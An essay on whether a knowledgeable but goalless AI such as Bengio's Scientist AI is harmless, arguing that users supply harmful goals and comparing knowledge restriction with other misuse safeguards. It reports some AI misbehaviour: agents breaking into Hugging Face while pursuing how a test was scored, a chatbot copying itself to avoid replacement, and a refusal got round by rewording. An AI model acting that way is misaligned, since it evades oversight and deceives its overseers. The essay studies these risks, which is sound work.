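# Human Users as the Source of Goals for a Knowledgeable but Goalless AI

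## Why would knowledge without goals seem harmless?

Arguments about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on what an AI system would want. In the best-known catastrophe scenarios, a machine pursues its own aim and people are in its way. Several scientists and philosophers answer that these scenarios confuse knowledge with goals. They argue that a system can know a great deal and want nothing, and that knowledge has no effect until somebody wants something. The standard reply is that knowledge and goals are indeed distinct, but the people who use the system have goals, some of them harmful.

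A goalless AI answers questions or makes predictions but isn't trying to bring about any outcome in the world. A weather model is a simple example. A far more capable system might explain how any disease spreads without caring whether anyone catches it. Some researchers want to build such systems, including Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, who have proposed a Scientist AI that would predict and explain without pursuing goals.

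### Knowing and wanting

The idea that knowledge alone moves nobody to act goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never motivate an action. He gives the example of a merchant adding up an account. The merchant's motive comes from wanting to pay a debt or go to market, not from the arithmetic, which only shows him how much money he will need.

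Reasoning about causes works the same way in Hume's account. A person who expects pleasure or pain from an object feels drawn to it or repelled by it, then reasons about how to get it or avoid it. Better reasoning changes what the person does, but Hume writes that "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". If someone cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that the two are connected will not motivate them. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume called reason "perfectly inert". Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that belief without desire produces no action, although *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* disputes how well the label fits Hume.

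Decision theory also separates knowledge from wanting. An agent can score each action *a* by the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over every possible outcome *o*, where P is the probability of the outcome given the action and U is the outcome's value. Knowledge supplies P, and wanting supplies U. If U is the same for every outcome, every action gets the same score, and making P more accurate will never break the tie.

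The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this point to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He noted that Hume's theory supports the thesis because it blocks the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would acquire beliefs that give it certain motives. But he argued that the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a very intelligent system might never acquire them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

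### The claim about AI

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. In his view, people expect intelligent machines to seek power because the only intelligent creatures they know are products of natural selection, which gave them both the ability to reason and a desire to dominate rivals. Pinker (2018) repeated the argument in *We're told to fear robots* and described the mistake as confusing beliefs with desires.

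In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador and AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or sharp claws, and no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't determine them. They pointed to other intelligent animals as support: female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.

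These arguments about what intelligence is and where human drives came from leave open the possibility that a process other than evolution might also produce drives. The engineer Eric Drexler tried to rule this out by looking at how developers make AI systems. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) wrote that evolution works on whole organisms, and an organism that fails to keep itself alive passes nothing on. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce errors on tasks, and developers keep the designs and training methods that give useful results. Neither process rewards a particular system for its own continued existence. Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role.

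Drexler's version is the most careful of the three, and he made it more so when he revised and renamed the essay in January 2026. In *The Resource Frame* he argues only about what emerges by default. He grants that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that some training methods or designs could produce lasting goals. Language models also learn from text by and about people who want to survive and gain power, and they can reproduce that pattern when the context calls for it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry is blunter in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), where he says that today's models would sit there until the end of time if no one asked them a question.

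Cyc, an older piece of software, is a large store of facts and rules about the everyday world, with routines for drawing conclusions from them. *Neutral AI*, an undated forum post, offers it as an example of an AI with no goals, motives or desires. Cyc does nothing until someone asks it a question. It then runs a fixed set of routines and stops, whether or not it has found the answer. *Neutral AI* concedes that Cyc could be said to have a temporary goal of answering, but that goal comes with the question and lasts only until the routines end.

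An online *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" gives a stricter definition. A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world. If we describe it as an agent with preferences, those preferences concern only which output should follow which input. A text predictor fits this description fairly well. Given the opening of a conversation between two students, it produces a likely next line without considering whether the students exist or what happens to them. It can also write lines for a character who badly wants something, but the desire belongs to the character, and a different opening would have produced a different character.

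### What follows if a system has no goals

Bostrom's case for expecting machines to seek power assumes that they have a final goal. An agent that wants something in the future is more likely to get it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from altering its goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. Drexler points out that this argument doesn't apply to an AI without a final goal. He seems right that such an AI has no motive of its own to seize power, however much it knows.

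It is a separate question how many real systems the argument covers. Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observes that AI development increasingly relies on systems with some capacity to act on the world and on other agents. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Readers of Boudry's essay cited the incident against him. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. People had given the agents a task, and the agents then pursued an intermediate aim that nobody had given them. They were not goalless in the sense defined above, so it would be a mistake to cite Cyc in their defence.

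People also disagree about whether an AI can be useful and remain goalless. Another forum post, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that a system able to push a long project past one obstacle after another will behave as though it wants the result. In the discussion of the post, a defender of this view nonetheless agrees that language models show no preferences that are coherent over time unless a prompt, or the software around the model, tries to give them some. *Neutral AI* also allows for a trade-off between capability and safety. The architectures it considers completely safe cannot do much, and a more capable question-answerer that understands human motives well might manipulate people to find an answer, a harmful error that would not require the system to have any ambitions.

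An AI without goals can still cause harm, even if no one with bad intentions uses it. But the claim that such an AI is harmless is strongest when the system really has no goals, and the reply that human users can supply them addresses that case.

### The reply: people have goals

Deliberate harm requires a goal and the knowledge of how to reach it. A goalless AI can supply the knowledge (P in the notation used earlier) while a user supplies the goal (U). *Why can’t we just build an “oracle AI” whose only goal is to answer questions?*, an unsigned explainer, calls misuse perhaps the most obvious problem with such a machine, because it would help the humans in charge of it do harm if they had harmful goals.

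The operator is the person or organisation that runs the AI system and decides what it is trained on and who may use it. A misuser is a person who uses an AI system for a harmful aim. Usually they are different people, and the operator would like to stop the misuser. But an operator can also be a misuser, in which case safeguards that the operator controls may not prevent the misuse.

Hume argued that reason alone cannot start an action. He inferred that it cannot hold one back either, because only a contrary desire can oppose a desire. He therefore called reason the slave of the passions, and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He was describing reason and passion within a single mind. If a machine does the reasoning and its users supply the passions, the lack of goals that made the machine seem harmless also makes it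 indifferent to what its users are trying to do.

Some tests that sceptics cite against frightening stories about AI show the same thing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) re-examined the transcripts of an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, in which a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had presented this as a sign that the machine did not want to be shut down. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email that announced its shutdown and spelled out how it might copy itself. Quanta concludes that people told the machine to care. That may well rule out a survival instinct, but it also means a few sentences from a user were enough to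 start the behaviour, and another user might give the chatbot a more harmful goal.

The people who make the claim about goals mostly know this. Zador and LeCun list weaponisation by bad actors among the real risks of AI, and expect that AI "can (and almost certainly will) be weaponized". They are calm about robot rebellion because "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it", but the other side could give the same reason for worrying about people. Drexler denies that capable AI is automatically safe. The FAQ presents goal-agnostic systems as the more promising foundation to build on, yet calls misuse "an extreme concern". In the discussion below the post, its writer puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 30 percent and attributes 75 to 80 percent of that to misuse. This is one person's guess, with no calculation behind it, but it shows that someone can fully accept both the claim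 and the reply.

Pinker is a partial exception, because he considers a malevolent human who builds an army of robots. He thinks the case is improbable because so many things would have to go right. The villain would need a thirst for mass murder, technical brilliance, and a loyal and competent team that escaped detection, betrayal and bad luck. Pinker is disputing how often the danger would arise, not the logic of the reply. But a knowledgeable AI might supply the technical brilliance, which would weaken his argument.

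### Taking away the knowledge

If users bring the goals, designing the AI to have no goals will not remove them. An operator can instead limit the AI's knowledge. This is called knowledge restriction, and it means the system lacks certain knowledge rather than having it and declining to share it. For instance, an operator might leave the most dangerous parts of a science out of what the system learns, so that a misuser who asks about them gets a poor answer.

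Training a model to refuse certain requests is different from keeping the knowledge out of it, though the two can look alike to a user. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so someone who finds a wording that gets past the refusal gets the full answer. Rewording the request doesn't help if the system never had the knowledge, though the misuser may still find the material elsewhere, or the system may be able to work it out from what it does know.

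In the earlier discussion under *Neutral AI*, one participant argued that an AI that can solve new problems would need limits on which questions it may answer, because someone could ask it for the source code of a more dangerous AI. The participant suspected that setting those limits would be as hard as building an AI that shares human values. Another suggested controlling who has access. Neither proposal removes knowledge from the AI, and both assume, as the reply does, that the danger comes from the person asking. That assumption leaves open whether restricting knowledge would be the main safeguard against misuse or one of several.

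## How does a person's goal get joined to the system's knowledge?

Scientist AI is the most fully worked-out design for a goalless AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. He and his colleagues have described the system's inputs and outputs, so we can see where a person's goal can enter.

### A system that only predicts

Bengio, in *AI Scientists* (2023), divided the work between two neural networks. The first proposes theories that might explain a body of data, and it proposes the more probable ones more often. In symbols, it approximates

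P(theory | data)

where the bar means "given". A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and is simple. Bengio compares this network to a pure physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment.

The second network learns from the first how to answer questions. It approximates P(answer | question, data), which is an average over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

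Suppose there are two theories of museum attendance: that it depends on the weather, with probability 0.8, or on the school calendar, with probability 0.2. Someone asks whether the east gallery will be nearly empty on a wet Tuesday. If that is 90 percent likely under the weather theory and 40 percent likely under the calendar theory, the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 percent.

Neither formula measures how good or bad an outcome would be, so the system has no U. But the second formula includes a question, which the user supplies. Bengio named the second network the "AI Agent" because a user could ask it how to achieve some goal and act on the answer. He considered the first network the safest kind of AI because it cannot answer such a question directly. Someone could still misuse one of its theories, but they would have to do more of the work themselves.

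*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller design, in which the name Scientist AI covers both parts. The paper argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to report a probability, and its training should give it no preferences. It also has no memory between questions, so the same question asked twice gets the same answer.

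The latest version comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which calls the system the Predictor and concentrates on how training could leave it without goals. The paper proposes labelling nearly all of the training text as things people said, and reserving a separate form for facts such as measurements and proofs. The Predictor then has to explain any ambition or fear in the text and has no reason to imitate it. The paper also requires that training never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone reads its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The rule about rewards is meant to ensure that the Predictor never gains anything by making its own predictions come true.

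LawZero describes the result as neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it doesn't care about the principle.

### Asking a factual question

Suppose a thief wants to steal a painting from a museum and has a Scientist AI that answers every question. The thief asks how many people will be in the east gallery at each hour on Tuesday. The question doesn't mention theft, and the system gives its best forecast. Only the thief knows the goal, and the thief joins it to the system's knowledge only when using the forecast to pick an hour. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that even a system that only answers questions affects the world through users who act on its answers.

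A curator planning a school visit might ask the same question as the thief. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) examines whether a clever enough system could find answers that help someone like the curator but are useless to someone like the thief. The paper begins with a chatbot, Claude Opus 5.5, that refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user instead asked what tactics an unkind coworker might use against them, the chatbot listed the tactics with examples.

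To find out whether better advice could avoid the problem, they modelled a defender and an attacker in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing power, so they may be unable to work out their best strategies without the AI's advice, which both can read. But an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can find the best reply much more easily, by solving a set of linear equations. Advice that always lets the defender play perfectly therefore lets the attacker do so too. The AI can avoid this only by giving the defender less than full help or by knowing who is asking.

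This result does not rule out partial help. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which revealing only some of the facts helps the defender as much as possible and the attacker not at all, while revealing everything does not. The crowd forecast seems closer to a simpler game of theirs, in which two players look for a treasure in one of two places. The defender's expected share rises from a half to three quarters if only the defender learns where the treasure is, but stays at a half if both players learn. The thief and the curator want the same fact, so it is hard to see which part of it the system could withhold from only one of them.

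### Asking for a plan

Next the thief asks how someone could take the painting without getting caught. This time the goal is in the question, to the right of the bar in Bengio's formula, but the system still doesn't adopt it. It can suppose that the painting disappeared and nobody noticed, then infer what the thief most likely did. Its answer is a plan, though producing it doesn't change anything inside the system.

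A user can get much the same result from a system that only judges whether statements are true. LawZero gives the example of a user who lists some steps and asks whether they would produce a deadly toxin. LawZero's guardrail, a check on the system's answers, is supposed to stop this question. Without it, the user could submit one list after another and keep the one with the highest probability of producing the toxin.

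A plan helps the thief more than a forecast does. The thief had to realise that crowds mattered before asking about them, but a plan may deal with things the thief never thought of, and it may contain intermediate aims that nobody asked for. A workable plan to steal a painting will include ways to avoid being stopped, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence would suggest, even if its author has no interest in paintings. Bengio and colleagues accept that such aims could return when someone asks their system for plans, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed can resemble pursuing a reward.

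### Asking again after every step

Plans go wrong. A guard comes back early, or a door that should have been open is locked. The thief reports each surprise and asks for the next move. Every question now contains the goal, everything that has happened so far, and a request for one action. If the observations up to step *t* are *o*₁ to *o*ₜ, the thief chooses

*a*ₜ = the action *a* with the highest P(success | *a*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, data)

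This is the ordinary rule of decision theory, with U set to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Predictor supplies the probabilities, and a separate step outside it chooses the highest one. Bengio had already described this arrangement in 2023, writing that a question containing both a goal and sensory measurements would turn the network answering it into an agent pursuing that goal.

The system's lack of memory doesn't prevent this, because the thief can keep notes and include the whole history in the next question. A program can also do this. Engineers call such a program scaffolding. It sends a question, carries out the answer, records what happened and sends the next question. Somebody still has to walk through the museum, but for a task done entirely on a computer, the program could handle every step after the person states the goal once. Bengio and colleagues note that a user might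 build an agent this way without meaning to.

In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Rob Wiblin raised the objection that the system would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio did not dispute that the conversion works, and LawZero plans to use it. Once it has a guardrail, LawZero wants to build an agentic Scientist AI that chooses actions by asking about their consequences. Bengio says changes to the training would preserve the safety guarantees. He worries that a clever enough agent could find questions that the guardrail gets wrong, so he wants the system to estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably.

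Bengio would have this agent ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The thief's question leaves out the safety goal. Bengio's precautions may well prevent a well-meant agent from going wrong, but they depend on someone keeping the safety goal in the question, and a person who runs their own copy with their own scaffolding can remove it.

### Changing the system itself

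A person who can alter the system's parameters can also train it further towards their own aim. Developers routinely do something similar for ordinary purposes. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers typically make a language model goal-directed by training it further on instructions and human ratings. Even a small change can introduce a preference. Their example is a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) that gives one category twice the weight of another.

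In the earlier routes, the person held the goal and the system didn't change. Further training puts U inside the system, which is then no longer goalless, so the argument that it has no motive to do harm no longer applies. The 2026 safety argument doesn't apply either, since it requires training that never rewards the system for its effects on the world. This route takes more skill than typing a question and requires access to the parameters. Operators have that access, and some may have harmful aims. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has access, since its trained parameters are available for anyone to run and alter.

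### What the designers concede

Bengio was more optimistic in 2023. He listed the use of AI by people with "nefarious goals" among the problems that his proposal would avoid altogether, though he was mainly thinking of the part that only produces theories. Two years later he and his colleagues wrote that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse." They explained that bad actors could turn the system into "an unguarded agent" by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continuously feeding back the results. They propose technical guardrails, security around the system and regulation, and stress that technical measures alone won't be enough.

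The 2026 work contains a theorem, and it would be easy to assume that it closes this gap. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that at any point in training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if using it with its guardrail in place would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors with similar error scores. C is the most that training could multiply that share. The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small, and the argument that they are is informal because nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

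They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a Predictor checking the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm on a large scale, it might have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users, always in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of a Predictor making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

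The argument's stated exclusions include people deliberately using an honest Predictor to cause harm, questions designed to trick the system, and the safety of agents built on it.

A proof of this kind could hardly cover misuse. It limits the danger from a Predictor whose estimates go wrong in a coordinated way, but the thief doesn't need wrong estimates. A perfectly honest and accurate Predictor would give the thief the best crowd forecast available. Better training would make the system less likely to be dangerous in the theorem's sense, but it would also make it more useful to the thief.

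The case for a small R also depends on how unlikely it is that thousands of steps will combine to produce a result when nobody is aiming at it. But a misuser is aiming at it. If the thief asks fifty sensible questions in the right order, the thief supplies the coordination, so it doesn't matter how improbable that coordination would be in a randomly chosen Predictor. We can infer what the system is inclined to do from how it was trained, but not what its next user will want.

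The guardrail might still catch the thief, since the designers can include theft among the harms it checks for. But Bengio and colleagues have to assume that an honest Predictor behind its guardrail is safe enough over a whole series of answers. They point out that many answers, each acceptable on its own, could add up to something harmful, as the answers to the thief's questions might.

### When the person does the planning

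The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case for catastrophic risk from AI concerns systems that combine three properties: advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what it would mean to gain power over people. A goalless predictor seems to fall outside this argument because it has at most the first property and perhaps some of the third, but a person could supply the planning and the awareness. For example, a thief who understands what guards do and when to give up could use a system that can predict how crowds move, and together they would have what the theft requires.

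The same could hold for much greater harms. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals or understanding of its own. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, planned the attack. A far more capable tool might let people with far worse aims do more harm. If so, the danger could arrive before AI systems become good at planning for themselves, because people can already plan and some want power.

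One objection is that this only relocates the agency. The person and the machine together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so his account already covers the pair. Bengio's three requirements for dangerous agency can be divided between them in the same way. The objection seems right as a point about definitions, since the thief in the story is an agent.

It still matters in practice whether a harmful goal comes from the user or the AI. The threat of prison may deter a thief, and the police can arrest one. A person directing a machine may also leave messages, purchases and a record of questions for investigators to find. Research on giving AI systems better goals won't help much if the harmful goal was never in the AI. The objection therefore doesn't show that the standard remedies for an AI with bad goals would work on a user who has them.

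Human attention sets a more serious limit. If the thief needs a minute to read each report and decide what to do, ten simultaneous burglaries that each need a decision every minute would take ten thieves. An AI agent that runs without supervision doesn't have this limit. This suggests that one person working through questions and answers could cause a very large harm only if it took fairly few decisions. Otherwise they would need accomplices, who have doubts of their own and might tell someone.

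Scaffolding weakens this limit, because a program can make the minute-by-minute decisions after the person has set the goal. But each decision the person hands over moves some of the planning to the machine. Handing over enough of them creates an AI agent with a human's goal, and it may pursue intermediate aims that its user didn't choose. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that turning their system into an agent could lead to a loss of human control, and the misuser could lose control along with everyone else. A cautious misuser might therefore keep making the decisions and accept the limit on scale, though a reckless one might not.

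## Does it follow that the knowledge must be restricted?

It is a short step from the reply to a policy: if users bring the goals, operators should keep dangerous knowledge out of their AI systems. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Deliberate harm requires a harmful goal and the knowledge of how to achieve it.
2. A goalless AI that has dangerous knowledge will share it with anyone who asks.
3. Some of the people who ask have harmful goals.
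4. The operator can't change what those people want.
5. Therefore, the operator must withhold the knowledge.

The premises are plausible, although the threat of prison changes what some people are willing to try. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because harm requires more than a goal and knowledge. A thief with a perfect plan still needs tools, a way into the museum, time alone with the painting and somewhere to sell it. If each of these is necessary, taking away any one of them protects the painting, and the museum can fit a better lock whatever the thief's AI knows. The argument seems to single out knowledge only because it includes just two ingredients, a goal and knowledge, and rules out removing the goal.

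*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" in which people can intervene at several points. A person first needs certain capabilities, only some of which come from AI. The misuse then causes harm by some route, and afterwards others can respond, for instance by punishing whoever did it. Governments already choose where to intervene. For example, much of the export control connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention limits access to chemicals rather than to information about their toxicity. Someone running a propaganda campaign with AI-written posts needs accounts that look genuine, so a social media platform can hinder the campaign by asking for identification or a small fee.

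Nor does withholding knowledge have to mean knowledge restriction. An operator could instead train the AI to refuse, or check who its users are.

### What would close the gap

The argument needs four more premises: misusers lack only the knowledge, operators can keep it out of the AI, doing so removes little of value, and other safeguards are weaker. Without the last premise, restriction might still be worth doing, but nobody could call it the main safeguard.

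Whether misusers lack the knowledge depends on who they are. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that when scientists publish research that could be misused, the misusers who gain most are those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. A world-class expert may already know it, and a complete beginner can't use it. The same should hold for an AI's answers, but an AI can also explain difficult steps and answer follow-up questions, which probably brings some less able people into the zone.

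Operators can keep knowledge out only if a model doesn't learn it from other material or work it out, and that is a technical matter. The cost is partly a matter of arithmetic. Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, so withholding it hurts legitimate users too. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose judging a measure by the product of two ratios, which in simplified form is

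(harm from misuse ÷ value of legitimate use) × (share of harm prevented ÷ share of value lost)

A restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes by blocking legitimate use. Suppose that misuse does a tenth as much harm as legitimate use does good. A restriction that prevents half the harm and loses 1 percent of the good prevents five times as much harm as it causes. If it loses 20 percent of the good, it prevents only a quarter as much harm as it causes.

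Anderljung and Hazell think that limits on capabilities are justified when safeguards later in the chain are not effective enough, the potential harm is large and the limits can be well targeted. They give the example of nuclear weapons, which states try to stop others from getting because it is very hard to defend a city against one. But they expect later safeguards to be better targeted in general, because whoever applies them can see what a person has done with the AI's output. Their conditions also cover far more than limits on knowledge, since they count output filters and limits on access as restrictions on capabilities. They think AI systems that could design toxins need restrictions, but even there they expect measures outside the AI, such as screening orders for made-to-order chemicals, to matter more.

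### Three meanings of "primary"

Someone who calls knowledge restriction the primary safeguard might mean that it comes earliest. An operator chooses the training data before training a model, and trains the model before anyone can use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) arranges safeguards in much this order, from the data to the model, the system built around it and the wider world. Pretraining data filtering, which removes chosen material before a model is first trained, is about as early as an operator can act, but acting early doesn't guarantee that the safeguard is effective.

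"Primary" could also mean that restriction reduces harm more than any other safeguard. To show this, someone would have to compare restriction with the alternatives for a particular kind of harm, and the result could change as AI systems or defences improve.

Or it could mean that restriction still works when other safeguards have failed. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Deleting code can't restore knowledge that a model lacks, although someone with the model's parameters might train it back in. This is probably the most natural reason to care about restriction for open-weight models, since their developers can't monitor or recall downloaded copies. But safeguards outside the model can also work after those inside it have failed. An email scanner can block a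 fraudulent message whichever AI wrote it, and a chemical supplier can turn away a suspicious customer even if that customer has removed every safeguard from a model.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far these meanings can come apart. All its figures are invented. It uses the formula

expected successes = harmful users × chance of success each

Suppose 10 people want to do a particular kind of harm, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.01, or one for every hundred such groups. If an AI raises each person's chance to 0.3 percent, the expected number rises to 0.03. The uplift is the 0.2 percentage points that the AI adds to a person's chance of success, compared with the other means available to them.

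The operator could filter the training data and remove 80 percent of the uplift. Alternatively, somebody could add a later check that stops half of all attempts, with or without AI.

| Chance of success with AI | No safeguard | Filter only | Check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (AI adds nothing) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.3% | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.014 |

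If the AI adds nothing, the filter has nothing to remove, but the check still halves the risk. At 0.3 percent the two are almost equally effective, and at 1 percent the filter is clearly better. The filter comes earliest in every row, but it reduces harm the most in only two.

The general rule is simple. Let *f* be the share of the uplift that the filter removes, *c* the share of attempts that the check stops, and *s* the share of expected successes that exist only because of the AI. The filter prevents more harm when

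*f* × *s* > *c*

With these figures, the filter beats the check only if the AI accounts for more than 62.5 percent of the expected successes, which happens once it raises the chance of success above about 0.27 percent. A filter that removed less than half of the uplift could never beat this check, however much the AI helped. At 0.3 percent, a check that stopped 54 percent of attempts instead of 50 would beat the filter.

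The result also depends on who runs the check. Suppose the operator runs it, and half of the 10 people use their own copies of the model without it. The check then stops only a quarter of attempts, which leaves 0.0225 expected successes at the 0.3 percent level. The filter still leaves 0.014, provided nobody trains the missing knowledge back in. If a supplier runs the check instead, the copies don't affect it.

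Saying that the chance of success tripled in the middle row sounds worse than saying that expected successes rose by 0.02, though both describe the same change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. The absolute figure is still incomplete without a measure of severity, since an extra 0.02 epidemics is much worse than an extra 0.02 stolen paintings.

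*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a fuller model of this kind to one threat, a lone attacker who tries to start an epidemic. Its six quantities include how many people could do the technical work, how many of them would try, how many would be caught and how many people might die. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent if AI systems passed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The AI would then account for about 85 percent of the risk. By the rule above, a filter that removed 80 percent of the AI's contribution would beat any check that stopped fewer than about 68 percent of attempts.

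This evidence for restriction is weaker than it looks. Righetti's 90 percent range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15 percent to about 13 percent. Part of the increase also comes from help with planning an attack and avoiding detection, and a filter aimed at biology might leave most of that help in place. Righetti also allows for AI leading more people to try, whereas the small example keeps the number of people who try at 10.

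### Would the same argument close the libraries?

A public library has no goals, but it holds plenty of dangerous knowledge, and its staff don't ask readers what they plan to do with it. A search engine offers much the same service to far more people. If the five-step argument were sound, it would apply to both, and few people would accept that libraries must remove their chemistry books.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that trying to build an AI model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. A fraudulent email is usually an ordinary email with a link, and the harm lies in the page behind the link, which the AI never sees. An AI that reliably refused to help with fraud would have to stop writing emails. They conclude that most defences against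 misuse belong outside the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to their essay, objects to blanket rules in either direction and argues that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or setting around it.

The library objection defeats the argument in its five-step form. It is much weaker once the missing premises are added, because they could be true of an AI and false of a library. The risk that matters is marginal risk, which is the risk the AI adds to a world that already has libraries, search engines and everything else a misuser could turn to.

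In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to assess the risk that an open-weight model adds. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without the model, looks for evidence that the model adds risk, asks how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states what remains uncertain. They found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked against this list were incomplete.

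They then judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones to find and fix flaws first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but a model adapted for the purpose let people without any skill produce pictures of a chosen person, and defences were poor. Both judgements concern the much weaker models of early 2024, and the first assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. The method should remain useful even if these judgements become outdated.

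Marginal risk gives a fairly good answer to the objection. An AI that only repeats what the library holds belongs in the top row of the table, where the filter achieves nothing, while one that turns scattered books into a working plan belongs further down. The first public libraries surely added some risk compared with the world before them, but they also did an enormous amount of good, so stripping their shelves would have failed the test of value lost. Societies do keep a few things out of libraries, such as detailed designs for nuclear weapons.

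### Is public knowledge already harmless?

An AI's answer may add to the risk of harm even if the information is already in print. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already known. Would-be attackers have to search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who draws attention to the most effective ones shortens that search.

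A library leaves most of the searching to the reader. A thief who has to find the two useful pages in a million books may give up, but an AI could point to them at once. Checking whether a library holds the same information is therefore a poor way to judge how much risk the AI adds. A fair test would measure what people manage to do with each source in the time they are willing to spend.

The risk from a goalless AI closely fits what Bostrom calls an "information infrastructure misuse hazard", the risk that an information system will serve a harmful purpose while working as its designers intended. He lists this separately from the danger of an advanced AI that acts on its own ingenuity.

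But in many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information so often outweigh its harms. Attempts to hide something can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir in his opinion, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A conspicuous gap in an AI's knowledge might likewise show a misuser where to look, although it wouldn't supply the missing information. He adds that policies of secrecy have often served the people who keep the secrets, and that each exception to open inquiry may weaken the habit.

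### When disclosure helps the attacker more

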